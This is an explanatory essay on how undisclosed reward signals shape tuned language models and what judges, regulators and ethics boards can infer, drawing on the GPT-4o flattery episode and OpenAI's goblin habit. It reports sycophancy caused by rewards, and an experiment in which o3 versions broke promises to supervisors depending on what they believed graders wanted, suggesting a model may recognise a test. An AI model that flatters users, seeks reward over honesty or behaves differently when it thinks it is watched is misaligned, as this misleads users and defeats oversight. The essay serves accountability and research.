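# Explaining a tuned AI model to non-technical reviewers when its reward is undisclosed

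## How rewards shape a tuned model, and what reviewers ask about it

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, from which it learns grammar, facts and many styles of writing, including bad ones. At that point it continues documents but does not reliably answer questions, decline requests or keep a civil tone. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant. This step is called tuning or post-training, and the result is a tuned model.

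Much of tuning relies on reward signals, which are scores that a developer uses to mark some replies as better than others. Training then makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more probable. Developers rarely publish the signals, the weights they put on them or the data behind them. A reward is undisclosed when a reviewer cannot see these things. Non-technical reviewers, such as judges, regulators and hospital boards, have authority to judge a model's behaviour but no training in machine learning. When they ask why a model behaves as it does, a large part of the answer may lie in rewards they cannot see.

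### From examples to preferences

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the classic sequence of training a model on supervised examples, training a reward model on preferences, and then using reinforcement learning to tune the model against that reward model.

In the supervised stage, the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers. At OpenAI, the answers come from humans or existing models, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The resulting model already talks like an assistant. The developer keeps an unchanged copy of it, called the reference model, as a point of comparison for the reward-based stage that follows.

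The next stage needs a score for each reply. In Go, the rules determine who won. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that text generation has no such rules for judging the result, so developers have to construct the reward from human data. Helpfulness is hard to write as a formula, but people can usually say which of two replies they prefer.

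Preference data records which reply a rater chose. The rater may be a person or another AI model. Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit. One reply explains the usual rule and warns that it varies from place to place, while the other is a confident yes. The rater picks the first. At minimum, the record contains the prompt, both replies and the choice. It may omit the rater's reason, which could have been accuracy, caution, length or tone.

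### From preferences to scores

A reward model is a model trained on preference data that gives any reply a single score. The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B, and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the gap is 1.0 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2.0 gives 88%.

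During training, the developer shows the reward model people's recorded choices between replies and adjusts it so that the chosen replies score higher. The worse the scores fit a choice, the larger the adjustment. With scores of 2.0 for reply A and 1.0 for reply B, the standard error measure (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice) is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B.

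If we add 100 to both scores, A has 102.0 and B has 101.0, but the gap is still 1.0 and the probability is still 73%. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability. In a disclosure, "The reply scored 102" is therefore uninformative without the score of another reply to the same prompt.

The 73% also doesn't show why raters disagreed. Of a hundred raters, 27 may have been careless, or all may have been careful but 27 had a different view of what a good answer is. The reward model represents both cases with the same gap of 1.0.

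### From scores to behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model a prompt, has it write replies, scores them, and adjusts the model so that higher-scoring replies become more probable and lower-scoring ones less so. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each reply's score with the average for several replies to the same prompt. If four replies score 3, 2, 2 and 1, the average is 2, so training makes the first reply more probable and the last less probable, and leaves the middle two roughly as they were. Adding 100 to all four scores would make no difference, because the average would rise by 100 too. Over a great many prompts, these small adjustments add up to habits in how the model replies.

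Unchecked, this process can drive a model into strange text that happens to score well. The classic remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a single reply, training then works with

score − β × log(probability under the tuned model / probability under the reference model)

where β (beta) is a number that the developer picks. Take a reply that scores 2.0 and that tuning has made four times as probable as it was under the reference model. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. With β at 0.1 the deduction is 0.14 and the reply still looks attractive; with β at 1 the deduction is 1.39 and most of the advantage has gone. Averaged over the tuned model's replies, the logarithm is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, and hence the name "KL penalty". So two developers with identical reward models can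 end up with differently behaved assistants because they chose different values of β. The same penalty ties the reward to the tuned model's probabilities mathematically, and some methods of reconstructing a hidden reward start from that tie.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the pairs of replies to adjust the language model directly, raising the probability of the preferred reply against that of the rejected one, with both measured relative to the reference model. Sun and van der Schaar place it in the same family as the older method, preference-based reinforcement learning, because both learn from preference data. If a reviewer asks for "the reward model", a developer who used only DPO can truthfully say that none exists, so the reviewer should ask for the preference data instead.

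### Several rewards at once

*Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, a 2023 Interconnects blog post from when this kind of tuning was first becoming widely known, identified the reward model as the one component that researchers had never been able to examine substantively. It called on leading developers to open access to it. In current systems, it is harder to identify what is undisclosed, because the score that drives training usually has several sources.

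*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a paper on how much errors in the reward matter, describes the developer's problem as "what you reward and how much". In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer, but the paper explains that developers must still decide what to reward, since they may also want to reward style, consistency or length. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use a rubric, a set of written criteria by which a language model grades each reply, and combine the grades into one score. A non-technical reviewer could read the criteria, which are in ordinary language, but the grades still depend on how well the judging model applies them.

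A single assistant may be trained with several kinds of reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction-following, and model-based checkers for science questions. For tasks without a checkable answer, a judging model compares each reply with a fixed reference reply, and a built-in penalty discourages long replies. For research reports, another judge rates each rubric criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. If a user asks why this model's answers are short, the length penalty is an obvious possible cause, but nobody would find it by reading the preference data alone.

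The weights in a reward matter as much as the criteria. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains a research agent (a model that searches for sources and writes a report), gives its weights: 0.5 for the rubric, 0.2 for format, 0.2 for the quality of citations and 0.1 for using the search tools enough. Suppose two reports get full marks for format and search. The first scores 0.9 on the rubric and 0.3 on citations, for a total of 0.81. The second scores 0.7 on the rubric and 0.9 on citations, for a total of 0.83, so training favours the better-cited report. Moving 0.1 of the weight from citations to the rubric changes the totals to 0.87 and 0.81, and training then favours the report with poor citations, even though the criteria are the same. If a developer publishes its criteria but not its weights, reviewers therefore can't tell which of the two kinds of report it trained the agent to write.

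*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) also reports its reward weights, a ratio of 9 to 1 between rubric grades and a rule-based check, for a model that predicts how a software environment will respond to an agent. Neither of these two systems is a general chat assistant, though, and reviewers mostly have to judge chat assistants. Reports on chat assistants tend to name the components of the reward but say less about their weights. *GLM-5* (2026) names three dimensions that its general training aims at (correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on the particular task) and three types of signal that serve them. It also describes the trade-off between signals: rules are precise and easy to interpret but cover only what someone can state as a rule, while judging models are harder to exploit but less consistent. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like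 criteria in several production systems, including GLM-5, and describes these practices as often only partially documented.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs furthest from the classic order. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, dropped conventional reward models that output only a number. Programs and test cases score the tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, the developers wrote rubric-guided training data, and the model being trained also acts as the judge, learning to judge and to answer at the same time. They trained separate specialist models this way, in areas such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single final model to match the probabilities of more than ten specialists, each with its own weight. The rewards therefore shape the final model indirectly. Anyone requesting "the reward behind DeepSeek-V4" would have to ask for the checkers, rubrics and judges, as well as the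 weight given to each specialist. The judge also changed during training, so a copy taken at the end might not give the same scores that the model received earlier.

The mix of reward signals can also include user feedback. OpenAI asks whether a candidate signal captures answers that are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with its model spec, the document in which a developer states how its models should behave. These aims can conflict, since a user may well dislike a correct answer. How training resolves such conflicts depends on the weight given to each signal, and OpenAI writes that the signals and "their relative weighting" shape the model's behaviour at the end of training.

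### What the reviewers want to know

Four hypothetical reviewers each have a question about a model. A bank customer lost money after a chatbot assured her that she could reverse a transfer, and the judge hearing her claim wants to know whether the developer trained the chatbot to reassure people when it had no grounds to. An official at a regulator is investigating a companionship app and asks whether its training rewarded replies that keep teenagers talking. A procurement officer comparing assistants for a city's housing department asks why one of them hardly ever admits to not knowing something. A hospital ethics board has a transcript in which an assistant told a patient's daughter that stopping dialysis was a reasonable choice, and asks why the assistant said that.

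"Why did it do that" has at least four meanings, and the board's question could carry any of them.

The question may be about what happened inside the model when it wrote this reply. The answer would then describe the text the model was working from (the daughter's message, the hospital's standing instructions and the earlier conversation) and how the model turned that text into a reply. An investigator with access to the model can study this without knowing the reward, by changing the daughter's wording and running the model again or by examining its internal activity. Knowing the reward would not be enough to answer the question, because even if training had favoured agreement with relatives, something else could have produced this reply.

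Or the board may be asking what in training made the assistant tend to endorse whatever relatives propose. One transcript cannot establish that it has this tendency; someone would first have to try many similar conversations. If it does, the cause could be a reward signal, the supervised examples, or the text of the original training. This reading of the board's question depends most directly on the reward. Without knowing the reward, an investigator can argue for one cause over another, sometimes well, but cannot check the argument against the signals the developer used.

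A third possibility is that the board wants to know what the developer intended. The evidence for this is the model spec, internal instructions and testimony from the people who designed the training. The reward alone does not reveal intention, because developers sometimes reward things by accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins to a reward that the company's staff gave unknowingly. Similarly, OpenAI withdrew flattery from GPT-4o in 2025 that its own model spec discouraged. But a reviewer who has only the spec cannot tell whether the training served the developer's aim, so the reviewer needs both the spec and the reward to see any gap between them.

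Finally, the board may be asking whether the reply was justified. That depends on the patient's wishes, the clinical facts, the law on consent and the hospital's standards. A high reward shows that raters, a rubric or a program scored that kind of reply highly, perhaps wrongly. The reward is more relevant to blame than to justification, because it can help show whether the developer should have foreseen the behaviour.

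A behavioural rationale explains why tuning made a model behave as it does, covering both what the training rewarded and whether the developer meant to reward it. The regulator's official and the procurement officer need at least the part about training, and the judge probably needs all of it. The ethics board may not need one at all. If its members want to know whether anyone should say such a thing to a frightened relative, a reply from the developer that "we design our assistant to respect patient autonomy" describes an intention but doesn't answer their question.

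## What stays unexplained when the reward is undisclosed

A behavioural rationale names a cause in training. Most reviewers, though, have only conversations with the finished model to go on, and these rarely settle the cause. The argument goes like this:

1. The reviewer wants to know what in the training caused the behaviour.
2. Two or more different rewards could have produced the same replies in every conversation the reviewer has seen.
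3. Those rewards may differ in what the developer was trying to achieve, and in how they make the model behave in other conversations.
4. So the conversations alone cannot establish which reward the developer used, whether the developer intended the behaviour, or where else it will appear.

Philosophers of science call it underdetermination when the evidence fits more than one explanation. Here, the claim that different rewards can produce the same replies needs defending.

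Suppose one developer rewards replies that are correct and another rewards replies that agree with the user. A user writes that the largest number that divides both 12 and 18 is 6, and asks if that's right. Both developers would give full marks to "Yes, it's 6", as they would to a yes whenever the user is right. If the user is right in all of a reviewer's transcripts, collecting more of the same kind won't show which reward was used. The two rewards differ only when the user is wrong. If the user says 4, the first developer would reward a correction and the second would reward a yes.

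*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model, Gemma 2B Instruct, on problems much like this one. In the training examples, the user always proposed a correct answer, and the assistant praised the user, confirmed the answer and worked through the problem. No example showed the assistant accepting a mistake, but the trained model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Adding a line to the training prompts saying that the user was correct reduced this habit under most wordings, even though the training replies stayed the same. The effect was fragile, since "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". This was supervised training on examples, so it doesn't test hidden rewards directly, but it shows that someone who read only the replies could not have told whether the model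 would learn to agree only with correct answers or with wrong ones too.

Asking a model questions where the user is wrong works well for measuring how often it agrees with false beliefs. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. A result like that is strong evidence against the explanation that the developer rewarded only correctness and the model learned exactly that. But the developer may have rewarded agreement, or rewarded user approval, which agreement tends to bring, or done neither and trained the model on examples in which the user happened to be right. More tests can rule out some of these explanations, though formal results show limits on how well rewards can be recovered from behaviour.

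### Why the weights matter

A list of the reward signals may not settle the matter either, because changing only their weights can reverse which reply training favours, as in the earlier example of the two research reports. Suppose a user shows an assistant a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest reply points out the flaw, and a flattering reply praises the plan. The developer combines two scores, one from a primary signal that favours accuracy and one for user approval. The numbers in this example are invented.

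| Reply | Primary signal | User approval | Total at weights 0.8 / 0.2 | Total at weights 0.4 / 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Flattering | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest reply scores 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 and wins easily. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.58. The two replies tie at 0.65 when the weights are equal.

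Suppose instead that the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2 but the raters behind the primary signal start to favor flattery. That signal now gives the honest reply 0.7 and the flattering one 0.8, and the totals are 0.62 and 0.82. Users see the same flattery as before, and the transcripts could be identical, but the remedy is different. The developer can reduce the weight on user approval if it is too high, but no choice of weights will help if the raters are at fault, because the flattering reply now scores higher on both signals. A judge might also see the two cases differently, since in one the developer chose to give more weight to pleasing users and in the other it failed to supervise its raters.

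### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes one such exchange. A user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

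Outsiders could see all of this, and could tell it was new by comparing it with older conversations, but they couldn't see what had changed in the training. OpenAI admits that its release notes said too little about the changes, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said only that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality" when he announced it on X. Outside experts quoted by Fortune (2025) considered sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) an industry-wide problem that developers could fully fix only by changing how they train models. This reasonably explains why chatbots flatter, but not why this one became so much worse that week.

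OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post written just after the company withdrew the update, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on "short-term feedback". Almost any of the rewards discussed so far would fit that description. In a longer post on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An outsider could not have learned from any number of conversations with the model that this primary signal existed, or that a new one had weakened it.

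Even so, the longer post doesn't give the weights of the reward signals or report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery went away. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that the changes "may have" contributed to the flattery, so the explanation is best read as a well-informed hypothesis.

The interviews partly support this explanation. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But after OpenAI went back to a version from late March, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which the reporters take to include the restored version. If they are right, a signal added in April cannot be the whole cause.

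OpenAI's model spec discouraged sycophancy, so the flattery went against the company's stated aim. It is less clear whether OpenAI saw it coming. OpenAI writes that some expert testers found the model slightly "off" but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the reporters that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Four employees said that users in the trial were more likely to come back daily. A judge deciding whether the harm was foreseeable would need the internal messages as well as the reward.

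### The goblin habit

The goblin case is less serious, and OpenAI has explained it in more detail. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Users collected examples such as "sensible little goblin". According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem*, people using GPT-5.5 to run software agents in April 2026 noticed that it kept calling bugs gremlins.

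Outsiders also had a clue in OpenAI's published instructions for Codex, its coding tool, which barred GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces a post in which Ethan Mollick inferred from this line that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. He posted it the day before OpenAI explained the habit. He was right, but the instruction contained nothing about the cause.

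With earlier models, a careful outsider could have learned more than this. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression only weakly connected to what the reply needs to communicate. Identifying one requires repeated observations in comparable contexts and a baseline of language written for a similar purpose. ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, including one called "Nerdy" until OpenAI retired it in mid-March 2026. Before then, an outsider could have asked each personality the same few hundred questions, counted the mentions of goblins, and probably found that most came from Nerdy.

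OpenAI found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. This doesn't show that a reward was responsible. The Nerdy instructions told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might well lead a model to mention goblins more often even without a special reward for them. OpenAI writes that the instructions partly explained the habit.

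The evidence about the reward came from a comparison that only the developer could make. OpenAI compared how its reward signals had scored the model's training replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with how they had scored replies to the same tasks containing neither word. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favouring replies with the creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This figure counts datasets rather than replies. In its post, OpenAI doesn't report how large the advantage was, or whether the signal favoured the creature words themselves or the playfulness of the replies that contained them. OpenAI could help settle this by replacing only the creature word and checking whether the reply's score drops, but the post doesn't mention such a test.

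The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but over training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI explains that developers reuse some of a model's replies as training examples, so a rewarded tic can get into the examples and become more common in the next round. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's supervised training examples. Someone who tested only GPT-5.5 would have had no Nerdy setting to examine and no reason to suspect that one was involved.

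OpenAI's post doesn't state whether human raters, a reward model or a rubric produced the scores, and people tend to fill gaps like this. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributes the reward to human evaluators who ranked playful replies higher, which could be true. The difference matters to anyone checking the fix, who would need to look at the instructions to raters if humans produced the scores, and otherwise at the reward model or the rubric.

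OpenAI wrote both accounts about its own product and released no scores, weights or training data that an outsider could use to check them. For GPT-4o, reviewers at least have the interviews as well. The Engadget and Indian Express articles about the goblins take their figures from OpenAI's post, so a reviewer who finds the 76.2% in several places still has only one source for it.

### When testing the behaviour is enough

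One objection is that reviewers don't need to know the reward. A food inspector who finds salmonella in a kitchen can close the kitchen before anyone knows how the bacteria got there, and perhaps a reviewer can likewise reject a model for bad behavior before anyone has explained what caused it.

For some decisions that's right. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions on a Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on the Monday. According to its post of 2 May, the work of fully understanding what went wrong came after the withdrawal. The behaviour was reason enough to act. The same goes for restricting a use, warning users, correcting bad advice people have already received, or choosing between two products for a defined job. The procurement officer comparing assistants for a housing department can put a few hundred of the department's real questions to each, including some that have no known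 answer, and reject the one that bluffs, even if she never learns why it does.

Test results are not enough when a decision depends on fault or on behaviour outside the tests. A judge deciding whether a bank's chatbot was trained to give groundless reassurance can't find out by measuring how often it reassures people. A regulator asking whether a companionship app rewarded long conversations with teenagers has the same difficulty, since conversations may be long because the app is useful. Test results can also mislead an inspector deciding whether to accept a repair. The instruction in Codex was meant to suppress the goblins without retraining GPT-5.5, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to remove the instruction. An inspector who tested only the repaired product might conclude that the habit had gone.

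Tests can also miss the problem. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's evaluations generally looked good and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy.

A model may also behave differently when it expects to be graded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for this in unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 model. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that graders rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The documents made little difference to the version from early in training but a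 large difference to the late version. These versions came from a training run without safety training, so the result does not show that any released product behaves this way. It does mean that good test results are weaker evidence when a model may recognise the test.

### When disclosure is not enough

The opposite objection is that reviewers could get the reward and still not have an explanation. OpenAI had all its reward signals and training records, and it still took months to find the source of the goblins. It measured the rise in November 2025 but connected it to the Nerdy personality only after releasing GPT-5.4 a few months later. By the time it found the root cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training. Part of the delay was due to priorities, since the early numbers did not look alarming, so the case doesn't show that such a search has to take months. But the records are of little use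 until someone suspects a particular behaviour.

Knowing the reward can even mislead reviewers about where a behavior will appear. A reviewer who knew that OpenAI rewarded creature words only under the Nerdy instructions would reasonably have expected the habit only there, but it spread further. Desirable traits spread as well. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements well outside the areas they had trained on.

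The reward also does not determine what the model has learned to pursue. Højmark and colleagues recall a well-known example in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, so "it wants the coin" would have been a wrong explanation even though the reward was known. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on the o3 experiments, raises a similar possibility for language models, which could learn to follow whatever the grader seems to prefer. This strategy would earn a high reward "under almost any reward function", so disclosing the reward would not rule it out.

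The best evidence on full disclosure comes from OLMo 3, a family of models whose training data and model copies from each stage of tuning are public. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the 7-billion-parameter version factual questions that it could answer correctly, then had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference tuning and 32% of the time afterwards.

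The researchers then looked for the cause in the preference data, as a reviewer with full access would. Only 4% of the examples were conversations with more than one exchange. The user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, and the model did not give in to a wrong correction in any of them. Across the whole dataset, the preferred replies agreed with users about as often as the rejected ones. When exactly one of the two replies accepted a false claim by the user, that reply was preferred only 10.6% of the time. A reviewer reading this data would conclude that it discouraged sycophancy. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible for the habit did not reduce it.

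The important factor was which models had written the replies. In about half the data, the large model Qwen3-32B had written every preferred reply and the very small Qwen3-0.6B every rejected reply. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, and the tuned model seems to have learned this tendency from replies unrelated to objections. Tuning on this part of the data alone produced a rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's replies became the preferred ones, lowered the rate to 0.6%. The experiments cover only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy, so larger models may differ.

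A reviewer could not have found the cause just by reading the public data. The researchers could find it only because they had the data, knew which models had written the replies and could repeat the tuning with changes. Reviewers who request preference data should therefore also ask who or what wrote each reply.

Disclosing every score may still leave a judge's influence unexplained. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of made-up words or numbers. A judging model with a built-in preference for one animal, such as elephants, scored the lists and passed on only the scores. In 17 of 48 experimental set-ups, the trained model's own preferences moved detectably towards the judge's animal, compared with a second run whose judge preferred a different one. The effects were small, the models had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the researchers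 detected no effect when the judge came from a different model family, so there is little reason yet to suspect this in any particular product. But the lists never mentioned elephants, and a reviewer who had every list and score would have found nothing about elephants in them. The preference was in the judge's instructions or earlier training, which a developer could leave out even while disclosing every score.

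## Reading what the developer has published

Reviewers can read a developer's public documents before they request anything. The hospital board asking why an assistant endorsed stopping dialysis might begin with the model spec, and then look for a system card, which reports how the developer tested a model and what safeguards it added. After that come the release notes and any incident report. For a few models, a technical adviser could also download the training data and code. Each document helps with only some of the four meanings of "why":

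| Document | What happened in this reply | What in training caused the habit | What the developer intended | Whether the reply was justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model spec | No | Weak evidence | Yes, as published | Only by the developer's own standard |
| System card | Rarely | Shows whether tests found the habit, seldom its cause | In part | No |
| Release notes | May identify the model version | May show when the habit began | Sometimes | No |
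| Incident report | Sometimes | Sometimes, on the developer's word | Sometimes | May admit fault |
| Training data and code | No | Yes, if experts can run experiments | In part | No |

### What a model spec is evidence of

Few developers publish a spec. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, August 2026) counted two, OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. It excludes Meta's acceptable-use policy and Google's app guidelines, although McMullan and Frazier think a reader could piece together something like a constitution from Google's various documents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), part of a project that grades AI companies on safety, also found no detailed spec for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. For those companies' models, a reviewer has to look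 for the developer's intentions in contracts, advertising or testimony.

The two published specs disagree in places. According to McMullan and Frazier, OpenAI allows its models some white lies, while Anthropic forbids them almost entirely. If the hospital's assistant falsely told the patient's daughter that she had asked all the right questions, that would conflict with Anthropic's published intentions but perhaps not with OpenAI's.

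Reviewers should also check that the spec covers the product. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* applies to its general-access models, and Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI's Model Spec puts OpenAI's own instructions first, then those of the business that built the product, then the user's. A reply that ignores the user's wishes may therefore comply with the Model Spec if the hospital's supplier told the assistant to behave that way.

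A spec might seem to be evidence of the reward as well as of intention. McMullan and Frazier write that specs influence a model's training data, the examples and "what behavior it's rewarded for". Anthropic states that its constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Techzine's *Anthropic publishes new constitution for AI model Claude* reports that the company trains Claude on the text and has models use it to generate practice conversations.

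A reviewer can learn something about training from a spec. But for a clause to become an effective reward, the developer has to turn it into examples, a rubric or instructions for a judge. The resulting scores have to track the clause accurately and carry enough weight against the other signals. A reviewer can't check any of this by reading the spec. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy while the company was adding a thumbs-up signal to GPT-4o's training.

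Anthropic's own evidence leaves the same gap. McMullan and Frazier quote its finding that the benefits of training on the constitution "persisted through RL post-training". This implies that Claude also went through reinforcement learning (RL), or reward-based training, whose signals could have reinforced the constitution or worked against it. Anthropic concedes in its announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the constitution.

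The same caution applies when a model does what its spec asks. Both companies tell their models to be careful with medical advice, but a careful reply doesn't show that either company rewarded careful replies.

The absence of a clause also doesn't show that the developer had no such aim. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Chan points out that a developer is unlikely to publish an objectionable aim, such as a secret loyalty built into the model. A company that rewarded its companionship app for keeping teenagers talking would probably leave that out of its spec.

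### Whether the model follows its spec

Chan distinguishes two kinds of evidence that a model adheres to its spec. Behavioural evidence comes from observing the model, through a reviewer's own tests, published evaluations or incident reports. The hospital board could gather it by running 300 conversations with worried relatives and counting how often the assistant endorses their proposals. Process evidence concerns what the developer does to make the model adhere, such as how it turned a clause about patient autonomy into training examples. Behavioural evidence can reveal a gap between intention and result, but finding the cause usually takes process evidence.

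Chan wants the system card to give a test result for every behaviour in the spec or explain why the developer did not test it. Chan also wants developers to report adherence after release and collect serious violations where people can find them. Chan suggests that developers name an employee responsible for adherence and describe, at a high level, how the spec influenced the training data.

Chan lists many weaknesses in these proposals. A figure such as 95% adherence may mean little. If a developer reports 95% for a clause on admitting uncertainty, the assistant might do much worse on a housing department's real questions if the testers asked easy ones, or better if they asked trick questions. A rival's 98% on different questions doesn't show that the rival's assistant is more honest. The acceptable figure also depends on the clause, since 95% might be fine for tone but would be appalling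 for a ban on sexual content involving children.

Pressure to report adherence could also make specs worse. A developer that expects its agent to do badly on "ask before changing records" could replace the clause with "act responsibly", which is so vague that hardly any transcript could show a violation. The adherence figure would improve, but the spec would be weaker evidence of what the developer intended.

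Outsiders may also be unable to verify that a developer followed the processes it describes. The process evidence most useful for a behavioural rationale, such as how the developer generated its training data, may be too commercially sensitive to publish. Chan notes that a government client could receive a less redacted version, so the city's procurement officer may learn more than the public.

### System cards and system prompts

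A system card is most useful for showing that a model has a habit, which a reviewer needs to know before looking for the cause. The GPT-5 card, for example, includes tests of whether the model follows OpenAI's ranking of instructions. But tests can miss behaviour that appears only in very long conversations, and many clauses of a spec have no obvious test in the card.

System cards usually contain much less about training. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the section on model training starts on page 8 and the next section starts on page 9, while the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse runs from page 21 to its conclusion on page 31. This makes the report more useful to a regulator concerned about weapons than to a judge asking why a chatbot reassured a bank customer.

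Sometimes there is no document to read. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google significantly delayed publishing the technical report and model card (a similar, shorter document) for Gemini 2.5.

Before attributing a model's habit to training, a reviewer should look for the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok made frequent antisemitic comments after what Chan describes as an unauthorised change to its system prompt, so a search for a reward that favoured antisemitism would have missed the cause.

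The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their assistants, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not for their most advanced systems. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) again credits Anthropic with publishing specs and system prompts. Anthropic's published prompts don't apply to its API, which other businesses use to build products on Claude. If the hospital's assistant is one of those products, the board needs the supplier's prompt, which it can request directly from the supplier.

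### Release notes

A system card describes the model the developer tested, but the reviewer's transcript comes from whichever model answered that day. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether outsiders can confirm that the two are the same. It studied nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that none published enough information for outsiders to tell. One person did the scoring, though a co-author audited the evidence.

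All nine companies give their models dated or otherwise versioned names. But customers can often use a more general name, which the company redirects to newer versions over time. DeepSeek, for example, has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has repeatedly replaced the model behind it. Only two of the nine publish a central list of the version each general name currently points to. A company can also change the system prompt, the safety filters or how it chooses a model for each request without changing any name.

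Release notes are useful to the judge in the bank case mainly for their dates. If the chatbot began giving groundless reassurance the week after an update, the update is a possible cause. The notes may not show which part of the update was responsible, as users of GPT-4o found. The judge should ask the bank for the exact model name and date in its logs, because a system card for the wrong version could mislead the court.

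### Incident reports

Of the documents a developer publishes, an incident report can come closest to explaining why a model behaves as it does. OpenAI named a reward signal as a cause in its accounts of both the flattery and the goblins. Readers will rarely find that information in a spec or a system card.

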